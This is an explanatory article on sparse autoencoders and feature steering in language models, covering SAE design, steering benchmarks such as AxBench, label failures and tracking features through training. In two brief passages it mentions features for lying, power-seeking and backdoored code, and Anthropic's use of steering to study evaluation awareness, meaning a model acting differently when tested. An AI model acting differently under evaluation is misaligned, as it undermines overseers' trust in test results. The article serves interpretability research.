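# Sparse features as tools for inspecting, steering and monitoring language models during development

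## How a sparse feature dictionary reads and edits a model

A sparse feature dictionary is a second neural network used to inspect a language model. It converts the numbers the model computes while processing text into a short list of active features. Many of these features respond to something a person can name, such as French text, online scams or a refusal. The most common kind of dictionary is the sparse autoencoder (SAE). Researchers first trained SAEs on small language models in 2023, to study how the models work. According to *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025), the step to full-scale commercial models came in 2024, when Anthropic and OpenAI trained dictionaries on Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4. Developers have since begun using features during model development to find the causes of faults, change outputs, choose tests and training data, and monitor training.

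### Activations and superposition

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it represents each token as a list of numbers called an activation. Most current language models are transformers, in which every layer reads from a running activation called the residual stream and adds its output to it. After ten layers, the residual stream is the token's starting representation plus the outputs of those ten layers. Layers pass information to later layers only through this sum, so it is a natural place to inspect the model.

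Reading a language model's activations one number, or "neuron", at a time mostly fails because single neurons respond to unrelated things. Shu and colleagues cite one that is active for academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) tested an explanation called superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction in the space of activations and letting the directions overlap a little. A space of n dimensions has room for only n perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions it can hold grows exponentially with n. The overlap means that one active feature makes its neighbours look slightly active too, but this does little harm when each feature is rarely active. Elhage and colleagues trained tiny networks to represent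 five features in two dimensions. A network kept only the two most important features when features were active most of the time, but kept all five, arranged as a pentagon, when features were absent 90% of the time.

Those networks learned from artificial data, and Elhage and colleagues thought it very unclear how far the result extends to real models. A mixed neuron also doesn't prove superposition. In *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out that neurons also look mixed when the feature directions are at right angles to one another but don't line up with the neurons. In both cases, the practical step is to search for directions instead of reading single numbers.

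### Encoder, sparsity rule and decoder

An SAE carries out this search without labelled examples. Its encoder takes an activation h, a list of n numbers, and computes a value for each of m features, where m is much larger than n:

z = σ(Eh + b)

Its decoder then tries to rebuild the activation from those values:

ĥ = Dz + c

Here E and D are tables of learned weights, b and c are learned offsets, and σ is a rule that sets most values to zero. Each column of D is the direction of one feature, usually scaled to length 1. The reconstruction ĥ is a sum of these directions, weighted by the values in z. Training adjusts E, D, b and c to make the squared error ‖h − ĥ‖² small over a very large sample of text. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4 activations from 40 billion tokens in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*.

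If an SAE were trained only to reconstruct activations, it could copy them through, because it has more features than an activation has numbers. Its features would not need to mean anything. The sparsity rule prevents this by forcing the SAE to describe each activation with few features. SAE designs differ mainly in how they enforce this rule.

The original designs set negative values to zero (an operation called ReLU) and add an L1 penalty to the training loss, equal to a constant λ times the sum of the values in z. The penalty pushes small values to zero, but because it grows with the size of each value, it also makes the remaining values too small. Gao and colleagues replaced the penalty with a top-k rule, which keeps the k largest values for each token and sets the rest to zero. This lets the developer choose the number of active features directly, but every token gets the same number,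 whether it is a full stop or a difficult technical term.

*Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) introduced JumpReLU SAEs, which give each feature its own learned threshold. Values below the threshold become zero and values above it pass unchanged, while the training loss adds a fixed penalty for each active feature, whatever its size. The number of active features can then vary from token to token. Training works by following slopes, but the jump at a threshold has no slope, so the paper substitutes an estimated one in a narrow window around each threshold. On Google's Gemma 2 9B, with dictionaries of about 131,000 features, JumpReLU rebuilt activations at least as well as top-k at equal sparsity, and human and automatic raters found the two methods' features about equally easy to interpret. On this evidence, someone who only wants to read the features has little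 reason to prefer one method to the other.

### A worked example

Suppose a model's activations have two numbers, and a dictionary has three features with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.8, 0.6). Suppose also that the encoder reads each feature by multiplying the activation and the feature's direction number by number and adding the products. For the activation h = (2, 1), the readings are 2, 1 and 0.8 × 2 + 0.6 × 1 = 2.2. If the sparsity rule allows one active feature, only the third stays active because its reading is the highest. The decoder multiplies that feature's direction by 2.2 and gets (1.76, 1.32). Subtracting this from h leaves errors of 0.24 and −0.32, so the squared error is 0.16.

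The same numbers show the effect of the L1 penalty. With only the third feature in use and λ = 0.4, the reading that minimises squared error plus penalty is 2.2 − λ/2, or 2.0. The penalty has lowered the reading and raised the squared error to 0.20, although the feature is just as present as before.

Adding a second active feature can make the result worse. The two largest readings belong to the third and first directions, and adding both gives (3.76, 1.32), which is much worse than one feature alone. The two directions overlap, so the encoder counts the shared part twice. A trained encoder has to learn to correct for this. Developers therefore often initialize the encoder's weights as a copy of the decoder's directions and then let the two diverge during training.

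*Qwen-Scope* (Qwen Team, 2026) is a set of dictionaries for Alibaba's open Qwen models. Each dictionary for Qwen3.5-27B reads activations of 5,120 numbers and has 81,920 features, of which 50 or 100 (at most about one in 800) are active for any one token. Each of the model's 64 layers has its own dictionary. With separate encoder and decoder weights, one dictionary contains about 0.84 billion numbers, and a full set of 64 contains about 54 billion, twice as many as the model itself.

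### Measures of quality

Researchers have not agreed on a reliable measure of a dictionary's quality, as McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *Gemma Scope 2* when discussing their own dictionaries for Google's Gemma 3 models. Developers usually report the average number of active features per token, written L0, and a measure of how much the reconstruction loses. One such measure, the fraction of variance unexplained, divides the squared error by the squared error of always guessing the average activation, so 0 is perfect and 1 is no better than the guess. If the average activation in the worked example is (0, 0), the guess has a squared error of 5, and the fraction for this one activation is 0.16/5, or about 3%.

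A low fraction doesn't rule out damage, since a small error may fall on a direction that strongly affects the output. Developers therefore also replace the activation with its reconstruction while the model runs, and measure how much worse the model predicts the next token. When Gao and colleagues did this to GPT-4 with a dictionary of 16 million features, the reconstruction scored 98.2% on a common scale where deleting the activation altogether scores zero. On the scale they preferred, GPT-4 with the reconstruction predicted text about as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's computing budget. The second figure is more informative, because deleting the residual stream damages a model so badly that even poor reconstructions score well by comparison.

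Some features never become active. Gao and colleagues call a feature dead if it has not been active in 10 million tokens, and without countermeasures up to 90% of theirs were dead. They initialized the encoder with the decoder's directions and added a training term that makes dead features reconstruct what the live ones miss. This cut the share to 7% in the largest dictionary. The live features are also not a complete list of the model's concepts. The developer chooses the number of features, and Shi and colleagues warn against reading it as the number of features the model has. Dictionaries can also split one concept over several features, and retraining can produce a different set of features.

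### Finding the right feature

Among 81,920 features a developer needs the few that bear on the problem at hand. The contrastive method starts from the problem. The developer collects texts that show some property, such as toxic language, and similar texts that do not, runs both sets through the model and the encoder, and computes for each feature i

Δᵢ = (average of zᵢ on the first set) − (average of zᵢ on the second set).

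The features whose activity differs most between the two sets become the candidates. If the toxic texts also happen to be shorter or more informal, features for length or informality will rank high too. A weaker version of the method uses only one set. In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for features of refusal in Alibaba's Qwen3 models by taking a request for help with hacking and a reply declining it, then ranking features by how often and how strongly they were active in the reply. Such a list can easily include features for apologies or computer security, and only a later intervention can distinguish these from features for refusal.

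To label features automatically, a program collects the passages in which each feature is most active and gives them to a language model, which writes a short description of what they share. *Mapping LLMs with Sparse Autoencoders* (Hussein, Raval and colleagues, 2025) used such labels to draw a searchable map of the 16,384 features in one Gemma dictionary. A large part of the map concerned programming. With labels, a developer can search for a concept by word or notice an active feature that nobody had thought to look for.

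A feature's label is a hypothesis that can be tested. McDougall and colleagues give a language model the description and a shuffled list of passages, and ask it to pick out those in which the feature is active. Features that are rarely active tend to do better on this test. The choice of passages also affects the score. Gao and colleagues describe a feature that is active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". An explanation that covers every use of "stop" scored highly under an earlier method because it catches all the true cases, even though it also catches many false ones. Developers who search by label may therefore find a feature that is narrower than its label suggests.

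### Steering, ablation and attribution

Finding a feature involves only the encoder. Changing the model's behaviour uses the feature's direction d. Steering adds a multiple of it to the activation while the model generates text, and leaves the model's weights alone:

h′ = h + a·d

A positive a strengthens the feature and a negative a suppresses it. In the worked example, steering by a = 3 along the third direction turns (2, 1) into (4.4, 2.8). The third feature's reading rises from 2.2 to 5.2, as intended, but the first direction's reading also rises, from 2 to 4.4. The size of this side effect is a times the overlap between the two directions, here 3 × 0.8 = 2.4. In 5,120 dimensions most overlaps are far smaller, but there are tens of thousands of other features to overlap with. The steering strength also matters because a large addition can exceed the original activation, as it does here,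 where the addition has length 3 and the activation about 2.24.

Some developers edit the feature's value in z and let the decoder rebuild the activation, as Hussein and colleagues describe. The two procedures give different results. Setting the third value to 5.2 and decoding gives (4.16, 3.12) instead of (4.4, 2.8), because decoding omits the reconstruction error of (0.24, −0.32). A change in output may then come from the missing error rather than from the feature.

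*Qwen-Scope* gives an example of combining reading and editing. A Qwen3 model mixed some Chinese into its answer to an English prompt. The developers ranked the features by their activity on the faulty answer, found a strongly active one for Chinese text, and suppressed it during generation, after which the answer stayed in English. The example demonstrates the procedure clearly, but it covers only one answer and does not compare suppression with a simpler remedy, such as an instruction to reply in English.

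Ablation removes a feature's current contribution:

h′ = h − zᵢ·dᵢ

Ablating a feature, unlike steering with a fixed negative a, changes nothing where the feature is inactive, so it is a better test of whether the model uses the feature. A feature can be easy to read yet have little effect on the model's predictions. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment by Gurnee and co-workers on single neurons that detect French text. Ablating one such neuron raised the loss, a measure of prediction error, by 8% in a model with 70 million parameters but by only 0.2% in one with 6.9 billion.

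Ablating every feature separately takes a lot of computation. With 50 active features at each of 64 layers, a prompt of 1,000 tokens contains 3.2 million feature activities to ablate. Attribution estimates all these effects at once. The developer picks a measure of the output, such as the model's preference for one answer over another, and computes its gradient g, which is how much the measure changes for a small change in each number of the activation. The estimated contribution of feature i is zᵢ × (g·dᵢ). If the measure is the first number of the activation, then g = (1, 0) and the third feature's contribution is 2.2 × 0.8 = 1.76, exactly what ablation would remove. In a real model, the output does not change in proportion to the activation, so attribution gives a shortlist of features that the developer then has to confirm by ablation or steering.

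An explanation based on features can be much shorter than one based on neurons. Shi and colleagues report that Marks and co-workers traced how a small model, Pythia-70M, makes verbs agree with their subjects. About 100 features accounted for most of the behaviour, while about 1,500 neurons were needed to account for half of it. But the model broke down when Marks and co-workers removed the part of the residual stream that the dictionary had failed to reconstruct, so the shorter explanation still depended on this unexplained part.

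### The linear probe as the standard rival

A developer who already knows what to look for has a simpler option. A linear probe is a classifier trained on activations from labelled examples, say harmful and harmless requests. It learns one weight for each number in the activation, and its output is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + v)),

the estimated probability that the property is present, where w holds the weights and v is an offset. It needs no dictionary, and McDougall and colleagues themselves describe good sets of SAEs as costly in comparison.

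A linear probe should be hard for a single feature to beat. In a ReLU or JumpReLU dictionary, a feature used as a detector is also a linear classifier, but its weights come from the SAE's training rather than from the task. A probe's weights can take any values, including the feature's, so the best probe is at least as accurate on the examples used to train it. Any advantage of the feature must therefore come from needing fewer labels, holding up better on unfamiliar text, or picking out a property that nobody had thought to label. Gao and colleagues searched for the single feature that best predicted each label in 61 datasets, and their features did better than single numbers from the residual stream. Those numbers are a weaker baseline than a probe, which can use all of them at once.

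Labeled examples can also produce a steering direction, which is the average activation over examples with the property minus the average over all examples. According to Shi and colleagues, Makelov and co-workers built a small dictionary of these directions for one grammatical task in GPT-2 small and compared SAEs with it. SAEs trained on text from the task came close to the dictionary in editing tests. SAEs trained on general text did worse on every test, although the researchers also spent less effort tuning them. Development work mostly relies on SAEs trained on general text, since the aim is to cover problems not known in advance.

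### Open dictionaries

Training a set of dictionaries is beyond most research groups, so much of the work depends on a few public releases. The largest, Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), covers every Gemma 3 model size from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, in both the pretrained and chat versions. Producing it required storing about 110 petabytes of data. Its dictionaries have roughly 16,000 to 1 million features, and they include some crosscoders, which are dictionaries trained on several layers, checkpoints or models at once. *Qwen-Scope* covers seven models from the Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 series, and *Llama Scope* covers Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. He et al. have announced another set for the chat versions of three smaller Qwen3 models.

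People can browse many of these releases on Neuronpedia, a public website. Its *Qwen3.5-27B* page lets visitors pick a layer, open individual features and search their explanations, but not run new text through the model. Outsiders have much less access to closed models. OpenAI published a viewer for its GPT-4 dictionary, but the model's weights are not public, so nobody outside the company can use the dictionary to steer the model or ablate its features.

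With these tools, a developer can nearly always find a feature that looks relevant to a fault. Whether the dictionary was worth the effort depends on the answers to three questions in each case. Did it reveal something about the model that an intervention or independent evidence confirms? Did it work better than a simpler method, such as a linear probe, a search of the training data or a careful reading of the outputs? Did it lead to a better decision about the model's data, training or release?

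## Steering Claude 3 Sonnet, and the tests of feature steering that followed

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, published in May 2024, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic trained three SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet, the company's medium-sized model. The SAEs had about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. All three took their input from the residual stream halfway through the model, where the researchers expected to find abstract concepts. On average, fewer than 300 features were active per token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. Many features in the larger SAEs were dead, including 65% of those in the largest, which left it with about 12 million in use.

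One feature in that dictionary responded to the Golden Gate Bridge. Nearly all of its strongest activations were on mentions of the bridge, and some weaker ones were on other San Francisco landmarks. It also responded to images of the bridge, although the SAE had learned only from text. When the researchers turned the feature up, Claude talked about the bridge, and the steered model became known as Golden Gate Claude. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt, 2026) recounts another example, with a feature for transit infrastructure. Asked for the best way to a grocery store down the street, Claude normally answered "Walk". With the feature set to five times its maximum activity, it answered "Walk across the bridge".

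The researchers steered by clamping, which means holding a feature at a chosen value α for every token. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, use the same procedure and write it out. They set the feature to α, decode, and then add back the reconstruction error that plain decoding loses. The whole procedure reduces to

h′ = h + (α − zᵢ)·dᵢ

In the worked example above, clamping the third feature from 2.2 to 5.2 gives (4.4, 2.8), the same result as adding 3 units of its direction. Unlike ordinary steering, clamping adds an amount that varies by token. It adds little when the feature is already strong, and the full clamped value when the token is unrelated and the feature is inactive.

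Templeton and colleagues also found features that may matter for safety. These responded to security holes and backdoors in code, social bias, lying, power-seeking, flattery, and dangerous content such as bioweapons. They warned against reading much into the existence of these features, since a model can represent lying without itself lying. Steering was the natural way to test whether such a feature also produced the behaviour, but Anthropic's first steering experiments were individual examples and did not measure rates or side effects. A footnote in the 2024 work, which Ronge and colleagues point to, gave a reason for caution by reporting that a feature's activity predicted the effect of ablating it much less well than attribution did.

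### Anthropic's test on social bias

In October 2024, Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* measured the effects of steering Claude 3 Sonnet with 29 features related to social bias and political ideology, each at nine strengths between −20 and 20. The researchers scored the steered model on two knowledge tests (MMLU and PubMedQA), a set of questions covering nine kinds of social bias (BBQ), and multiple-choice questions about abortion and immigration.

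Steering between −5 and 5 did little harm to the knowledge scores. The scores fell sharply outside that range, and the model could become unusable at the extremes. The safe range was the same for all 29 features, which surprised the researchers. Several of the features changed the answers on bias and politics within that range. Raising a feature for anti-abortion views from −5 to 5 increased the share of anti-abortion answers by 50%, and doing the same with a feature for left-wing ideologies reduced it by 47%. Ronge and colleagues object that a feature might leave knowledge scores unchanged simply because it does very little, but that doesn't explain the results for these features.

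The side effects were often as large as the intended ones. A feature labelled "gender bias awareness" raised the gender bias score by 10%, rather than lowering it as the label might suggest. It also raised the age bias score by 13%, although it isn't necessarily active in text about age. The anti-abortion feature increased anti-immigration answers by 21.6%, while the immigration feature changed them by only 3.9%. The best result came from a feature for multiple perspectives and balance. At a strength of 5, it lowered the age bias score by 17% and the disability score by 7%, with little or no loss of accuracy on the bias questions, but the overall bias score fell by only about 3%.

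Anthropic concluded that feature steering might not yet be a reliable way to make targeted changes. The experiment covered 29 features out of millions, estimated each answer rate from ten samples per question, and steered the user's question along with the model's reply. It compared steering with prompting only briefly, on abortion and immigration. In that comparison, a written instruction, which doesn't require training a dictionary, had intended effects and side effects about as large as those of steering a feature.

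### AxBench

In January 2025, *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues) systematically compared a dozen methods on the chat versions of Google's Gemma 2 2B and 9B, at two layers of each. The test concepts were 500 feature labels per layer from the public Gemma Scope dictionaries, so every concept had a feature that was supposed to represent it. For the methods that need training examples, a language model wrote 144 per concept, half of which showed the concept.

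To test steering, the researchers gave the model ordinary instructions and asked each method to work the concept into the reply. A language model acting as judge then rated the reply 0, 1 or 2 for the presence of the concept (c), for following the instruction (i) and for fluency (f). The overall score is the harmonic mean

score = 3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f),

and is 0 if any rating is 0. Two replies printed by Jørgensen and Hansen show how it works. Asked for places to visit in Montgomery, Alabama, a model steered with a "China" feature wrote a guide to Beijing. It got 2 for the concept and 1 for fluency but 0 for the instruction, so the reply scored 0. Asked how to say "good evening" in French, a model steered towards alcohol answered "Bonsoir" and added a warning about drinking. Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 gave it 1.5.

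Steering strength matters a great deal under this rule, because stronger steering made every method worse at following instructions. Wu and colleagues therefore tried 14 strengths for each concept, chose the one that scored best on five instructions, and reported its score on five others. The table gives the main results, with the average taken over all four layers.

| Method | What it needs | Average | 9B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 31 |
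|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | An instruction written by a language model | 0.894 | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| LoReFT | Training a small edit to the activations | 0.741 | 0.777 | 0.764 |
| LoRA | Training a small addition to the weights | 0.615 | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| ReFT-r1 | Training one direction to detect and steer | 0.543 | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| Difference of means | Average activation with the concept minus average without | 0.239 | 0.322 | 0.158 |
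| SAE feature | A dictionary and its labels | 0.165 | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| Linear probe | Training a classifier and steering with its weights | 0.098 | 0.108 | 0.099 |

Full fine-tuning, which the researchers had the resources to run only on the smaller model and 20 concepts, scored 0.676. A reply's lowest possible score above zero is 1, so an average of 0.165 means that at most about one SAE-steered reply in six scored above zero on all three ratings. In concept-by-concept comparisons, prompting beat the SAE feature 94.5% of the time, and the difference of means beat it by a modest margin, 58.7% of the time. SAE features did better than linear probe directions.

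A direction that detects a concept well can evidently be poor at producing it. Probes steered poorly even though they were among the best methods at detecting the same concepts. Wu and colleagues found a similar pattern when they chose the feature that best separated the training examples for each concept, rather than choosing it by its label. This raised the detection score from 0.695 to 0.917, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, but slightly lowered the steering score, from 0.165 to 0.157.

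### The replies to AxBench

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, turned this distinction into a way of choosing features. They separate input features, which track patterns in the text the model reads, from output features, which make the model write particular words. Their method first lists the 20 tokens that a feature's direction promotes most when the researchers apply the model's final output step directly to it, a technique called the logit lens. It then steers strongly with the feature on the neutral prompt "In my experience," and looks at the listed token that ends up ranked highest. If that token has rank r and probability p in a vocabulary of V tokens, the output score is

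(1 − r/V)·p,

minus the same quantity without steering. One run of the model per feature is enough, and no labelled examples are necessary.

Two features of Gemma 2 show the contrast. The first, in layer 8, was active on the word "primary" and had an output score near zero. Moderate steering with it had no visible effect, and strong steering made the model repeat "school". The second, in layer 22, promoted the word "hair" and had an output score of 0.81. Steering with it at the right strength produced a fluent sentence about a girl's hair. High input scores were common in the first half of the model and high output scores in the last third, and few features scored high on both. When Arad and colleagues kept only features with output scores above 0.9, the average number of listed tokens in a steered text rose from 0.5–0.6 to 1.1–1.4. This check is partly circular because the selection and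 the success measure use the same list of tokens.

On AxBench, an outside benchmark, the selected features scored 0.546 at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B and 0.470 at layer 31, roughly three times the original SAE scores. Selection explains only part of the gain. Arad and colleagues' own run without selection already scored 0.293 and 0.387, perhaps because they drew different instructions or because the judge's ratings vary. At layer 31, about three quarters of the improvement was present before they removed any features. Selection also narrowed the set of concepts being scored, because AxBench pairs each concept with one feature and removing the feature removes its concept from the average. The rival methods' scores still cover every concept. The higher average therefore doesn't help a developer who needs one of the removed concepts.

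Jørgensen and Hansen replied in May 2026 under a subtitle claiming that SAEs can outperform simple baselines. They suspected that the automatic labels were at fault and replaced them with tags that users had given to posts on 11 Stack Exchange forums. For each feature, they measured the share of tokens in a post where it was active and tested how well that share predicted each tag. After removing rare tags and features with a low output score, they kept the 50 best matches per forum. They then steered Gemma 2 9B at layers 17 and 32, choosing the strength separately for each match. On several forums the features came close to AxBench's score for LoRA. Performance fell only modestly when the researchers left out the output score, so better labels seem to have contributed more than filtering features by that score.

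Jørgensen and Hansen present their choice of strength as a correction to AxBench, which they describe as using one strength for all features. But Wu and colleagues report choosing a strength for each concept separately. The two studies differ more in their concepts. Tags such as "baseball" are simpler than many automatic labels, and prompting also scored higher on them. Jørgensen and Hansen did not train LoRA on the new concepts, so the LoRA figure comes from AxBench's original ones. The near-tie therefore compares feature steering on selected, easy concepts with LoRA on harder ones. The result also did not carry over to Llama-3.1-8B, which they could not steer well with its public dictionaries.

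Both replies therefore weaken AxBench's case against SAEs without changing which methods rank highest. Prompting still scores about twice as high as SAE features on the 9B model, even with the best feature selection by Arad and colleagues, and Jørgensen and Hansen acknowledge that their features don't fully compete with it. They suggest that the comparison with prompting can seem unfair because developers train chat models to follow instructions, but this training is a reason to use prompting when someone wants a particular output.

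Prompting doesn't always beat steering. In *Shifting Perspectives*, Siddique, Khalid and colleagues used part of the BBQ questions to build steering vectors for eight kinds of social bias. These vectors reduced bias more than prompting did, with an average improvement of 12.8% on BBQ. They computed the vectors from examples of bias and used no dictionary. AxBench scores methods only on adding a concept, so its ranking is weak evidence about how well they suppress unwanted behaviour, such as stray Chinese in a Qwen model's English answers.

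### Labels that do not predict effects

A developer who looks up a feature by its label and steers with it assumes that the label describes when the feature is active and that the feature's effect matches the label. Ronge and colleagues tested both assumptions on Llama 3.1 8B, using the public Llama Scope dictionaries, which have about 32,000 features for each of the model's 32 layers. They first reproduced the kind of success Anthropic had reported. A coffee feature in layer 18 was active on coffee words in English, German and Japanese. Turning it up changed the model's completion of "My favorite drink is" from a margarita to coffee.

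Other features with similar labels behaved differently. One in layer 29, labelled "references to coffee", responded to the letters "coff", including in "coffin". With this feature suppressed, the model completed a sentence about a funeral with "casket" instead of "coffin". A "Morocco" feature responded to "mor", including in "morsel" and "morals". These features have consistent effects, but on pieces of words, so suppressing one to remove a topic would also remove unrelated words and leave the topic's synonyms alone.

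More than 150 features across the model had labels that mentioned coffee. For five of them in the same layer, the researchers listed ten terms that should best fit each label, such as café terms for the one about café culture. Only two of the five lists activated their own feature more strongly than the other four, so the labels were little help in choosing between the features. Some features had labels with no visible connection to their behaviour. One labelled as being about climate change was active on more than 96% of all tokens.

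Even a well-labelled feature could have unexpected effects, which sometimes varied with steering strength. A tennis feature changed the model's answer about its favourite sport from baseball to soccer at a coefficient of 1, and to tennis only at 2. A feature for the health effects of coffee produced text about coffee at 5, text about tea at 6, and faulty grammar at 8. Turning up a feature about pigeons made the model name the American robin as an example of a bird at every strength tested.

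These are chosen examples, usually of one completion each, and don't show how often labels fail. Ronge and colleagues argue that a few easily found failures are enough to worry anyone who wants to use steering in a safety-critical system. That concern is fair if a developer picks features by label alone, but weaker if the developer tests each feature before using it, since a handful of prompts exposed most of these faults. Their observation that steering works best in the middle layers also seems at odds with Arad and colleagues, who found most output features in the last third. Ronge and colleagues judged layers by reading examples, while the output score favors features that promote particular words, so neither result establishes which layer a developer should use.

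Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, measured the mismatch over a range of strengths. They studied a feature in Qwen3-1.7B that was most active on disclaimers such as "I don't have personal thoughts or emotions". They asked the model questions about its own nature and collected 96 completions at each strength. Without steering, 87.5% contained a disclaimer. Suppressing the feature lowered the rate to 3.1% at the strongest setting, as expected from its label. But amplifying it also lowered the rate, to 34.4% at half strength and to zero at full strength. With amplification at half strength, the model often wrote in a contemplative voice about the nature of thought.

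Much of that text was poor. At half strength, the usual automatic check for very short outputs and repeated words found no breakdown, yet only 12 of the 96 completions were reasonably varied and free of repeated phrases, compared with 89 without steering. By contrast, moderately suppressing a disclaimer feature in Gemma 2 2B lowered the disclaimer rate from 97.2% to 61.1% and gave every completion a collective "we" voice, while the text stayed about as varied as before. Coherent changes of style like this one may be rare. The researchers screened the 50 top-ranked Qwen features and found no other, although most of Qwen's text had already deteriorated at the strengths where its style changed.

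Side effects can also depend on which features a developer steers together. In the Qwen model, suppressing any one of three features related to philosophy, disclaimers and wonder left recipes and car-repair instructions intact. Suppressing all three at the same coefficient sometimes produced a recipe's outline filled with meaningless codes. This happened in 7 of 72 completions, while random directions that distorted the activations by a similar amount produced such codes in 6 of 2,400. Five other sets of three features never produced them in 360 completions, though they did other damage. Testing features one at a time, as Anthropic did in 2024, would not have revealed the problem.

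### Uses in development

The best-supported use of steering is to test a suspected cause. If a developer finds a feature that is active whenever a fault appears, steering shows whether the feature's direction can produce or remove the fault. The 2026 results suggest that such a test should include several positive and negative strengths, random directions that change the activations by the same amount, unrelated tasks, and a person reading the outputs. After a positive result, the developer still needs to ablate the feature to check whether it causes the fault in ordinary use. Anthropic used steering for this kind of investigation when it studied evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5.

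Steering can also produce examples of a behaviour for tests or training data. Its unreliability matters less here, because the developer can discard bad outputs before using the rest. The quality can be good. When Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen amplified a feature for encyclopedic talk about AI capabilities in Llama-3.1-8B, that vocabulary appeared in 50% to 80% of completions on unrelated tasks, and 83.3% of the outputs were free of repeated phrases and reasonably varied. But if an instruction can describe the behaviour, AxBench suggests that prompting will yield more usable examples. The case for steering is strongest for behaviour that a model won't show on request, but none of these comparisons tested that case.

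The evidence favours other methods for controlling a finished product. Jørgensen and Hansen, who defend SAEs for research, call feature steering "controlled damage" and consider it less useful in production for that reason. A steered product would have to apply the intervention to every request, including those where the fault would never have appeared. Anthropic advised careful evaluation before anyone deployed a steered model. A developer who has found a harmful feature may do better to use it to decide what to change in the prompt or the training data, and then release the model without steering.

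## Following features through pretraining and from base model to chat model

A developer who wants to trace a feature back to the training data first needs to know when it appeared. It may have formed during pretraining, when the model learned to predict a very large amount of text, or during the fine-tuning that turned this base model into a chat model. Developers save checkpoints throughout training and can train a dictionary on each one, but each dictionary numbers its features independently, so feature 512 from an early checkpoint has no connection with feature 512 from a late one.

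### Three ways to follow a feature

The simplest method is to train the dictionaries separately, then pair features that point in nearly the same direction or are active on the same passages. In *Sparse Features Through Time*, a four-week course project from 2024, Inglis matched features between checkpoints of Pythia-70M, which belongs to a family of open research models with 154 published checkpoints each. Inglis reported that the matching worked and that simpler features formed earlier than complex ones. When a feature has no match, however, it is hard to tell whether the other checkpoint lacks the feature or its dictionary missed it.

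A second method is to keep training the same dictionary. In *Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training*, Xu, Huang and colleagues (2024) trained a dictionary on a model's first checkpoint, then used each dictionary as the starting point for the next checkpoint's until the end of the run. Activations change little between neighbouring checkpoints, so each update needs little training. On Pythia-410M, the first dictionary took 300 million tokens and most later ones took 15 million. The whole series of nearly 60 dictionaries took about 1.1 billion tokens, compared with about 17 billion if each had started from scratch.

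With this method a feature keeps its number, but its meaning can change. One feature at first responded to every use of the word "firm", including "hold firm" and "oil firm", but by the end of training it responded only to companies. Features left over from early training might also take up room that later ones need, which would distort the record of how features developed. Xu and colleagues checked for this by starting from the last checkpoint and working backwards, and found the same overall pattern.

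The third method is to train a single crosscoder on all the checkpoints together. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, introduced the design at Anthropic. For checkpoints numbered t, each with activation hₜ on the same token, the encoder adds up what it reads from all of them:

z = σ(Σₜ Eₜhₜ + b)

Every checkpoint therefore shares one list of feature values, but each has its own decoder:

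ĥₜ = Dₜz + cₜ

In the original version, training minimises

Σₜ ‖hₜ − ĥₜ‖² + λ Σᵢ zᵢ Σₜ ‖dᵢₜ‖,

where dᵢₜ is the direction of feature i at checkpoint t and ‖dᵢₜ‖ is its length, called the decoder norm. Unlike in most SAEs, this length can vary, and it indicates how strongly each checkpoint represents the feature. Suppose a feature for French has the value 2 on some passage, and the earlier of two checkpoints doesn't yet represent French. If the feature had a decoder norm of 0.5 there, it would add 2 × 0.5 = 1 unit of a useless direction to the reconstruction and also increase the penalty. Training therefore shrinks the norm towards zero at that checkpoint and leaves it large at the later one.

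A crosscoder can also follow a feature whose direction changes, because it identifies features by the text on which they are active. But its encoder takes activations from all the checkpoints together, so a developer can't add a new checkpoint without further training, and the compute required grows in proportion to the number of checkpoints. A crosscoder is therefore better suited to studying a finished run, while updating one dictionary from checkpoint to checkpoint is more practical for a run in progress.

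### When features form in Pythia

Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025) published the most detailed study of pretraining with this method, *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*. They trained crosscoders on the middle layers of Pythia-160M and Pythia-6.9B, with up to 98,304 features for the smaller model and 32,768 for the larger. Each crosscoder covered 32 checkpoints between step 0 and step 143,000, the end of training. Twenty of these were from before step 10,000, when the model changes fastest. The crosscoders reconstructed each checkpoint about as well as SAEs trained on that checkpoint alone.

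The study depends on decoder norms being a good measure of a feature's presence, so Ge and colleagues tested this with linear probes. For each feature in a small crosscoder, they trained a probe at every checkpoint to predict from that checkpoint's activations whether the feature was active. The probes' errors fell as the norms rose, with an average correlation of −0.87. This shows that when a feature's norm is large, a simple classifier can usually read the feature from the model. The labels came from the crosscoder itself, so the test doesn't establish that the features are the right ones.

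Most features followed one of two patterns. Some existed in the randomly initialized model, weakened suddenly and recovered around step 128, and then slowly faded. Others began to form around step 1,000, less than 1% of the way through training. Some of these formed abruptly and others gradually, and they reached full strength at various later points. Features that formed tended to stay. Most were present at more than 60% of the 32 checkpoints, and a feature that appears at step 1,000 and lasts to the end is present at 21 of them, or 66%.

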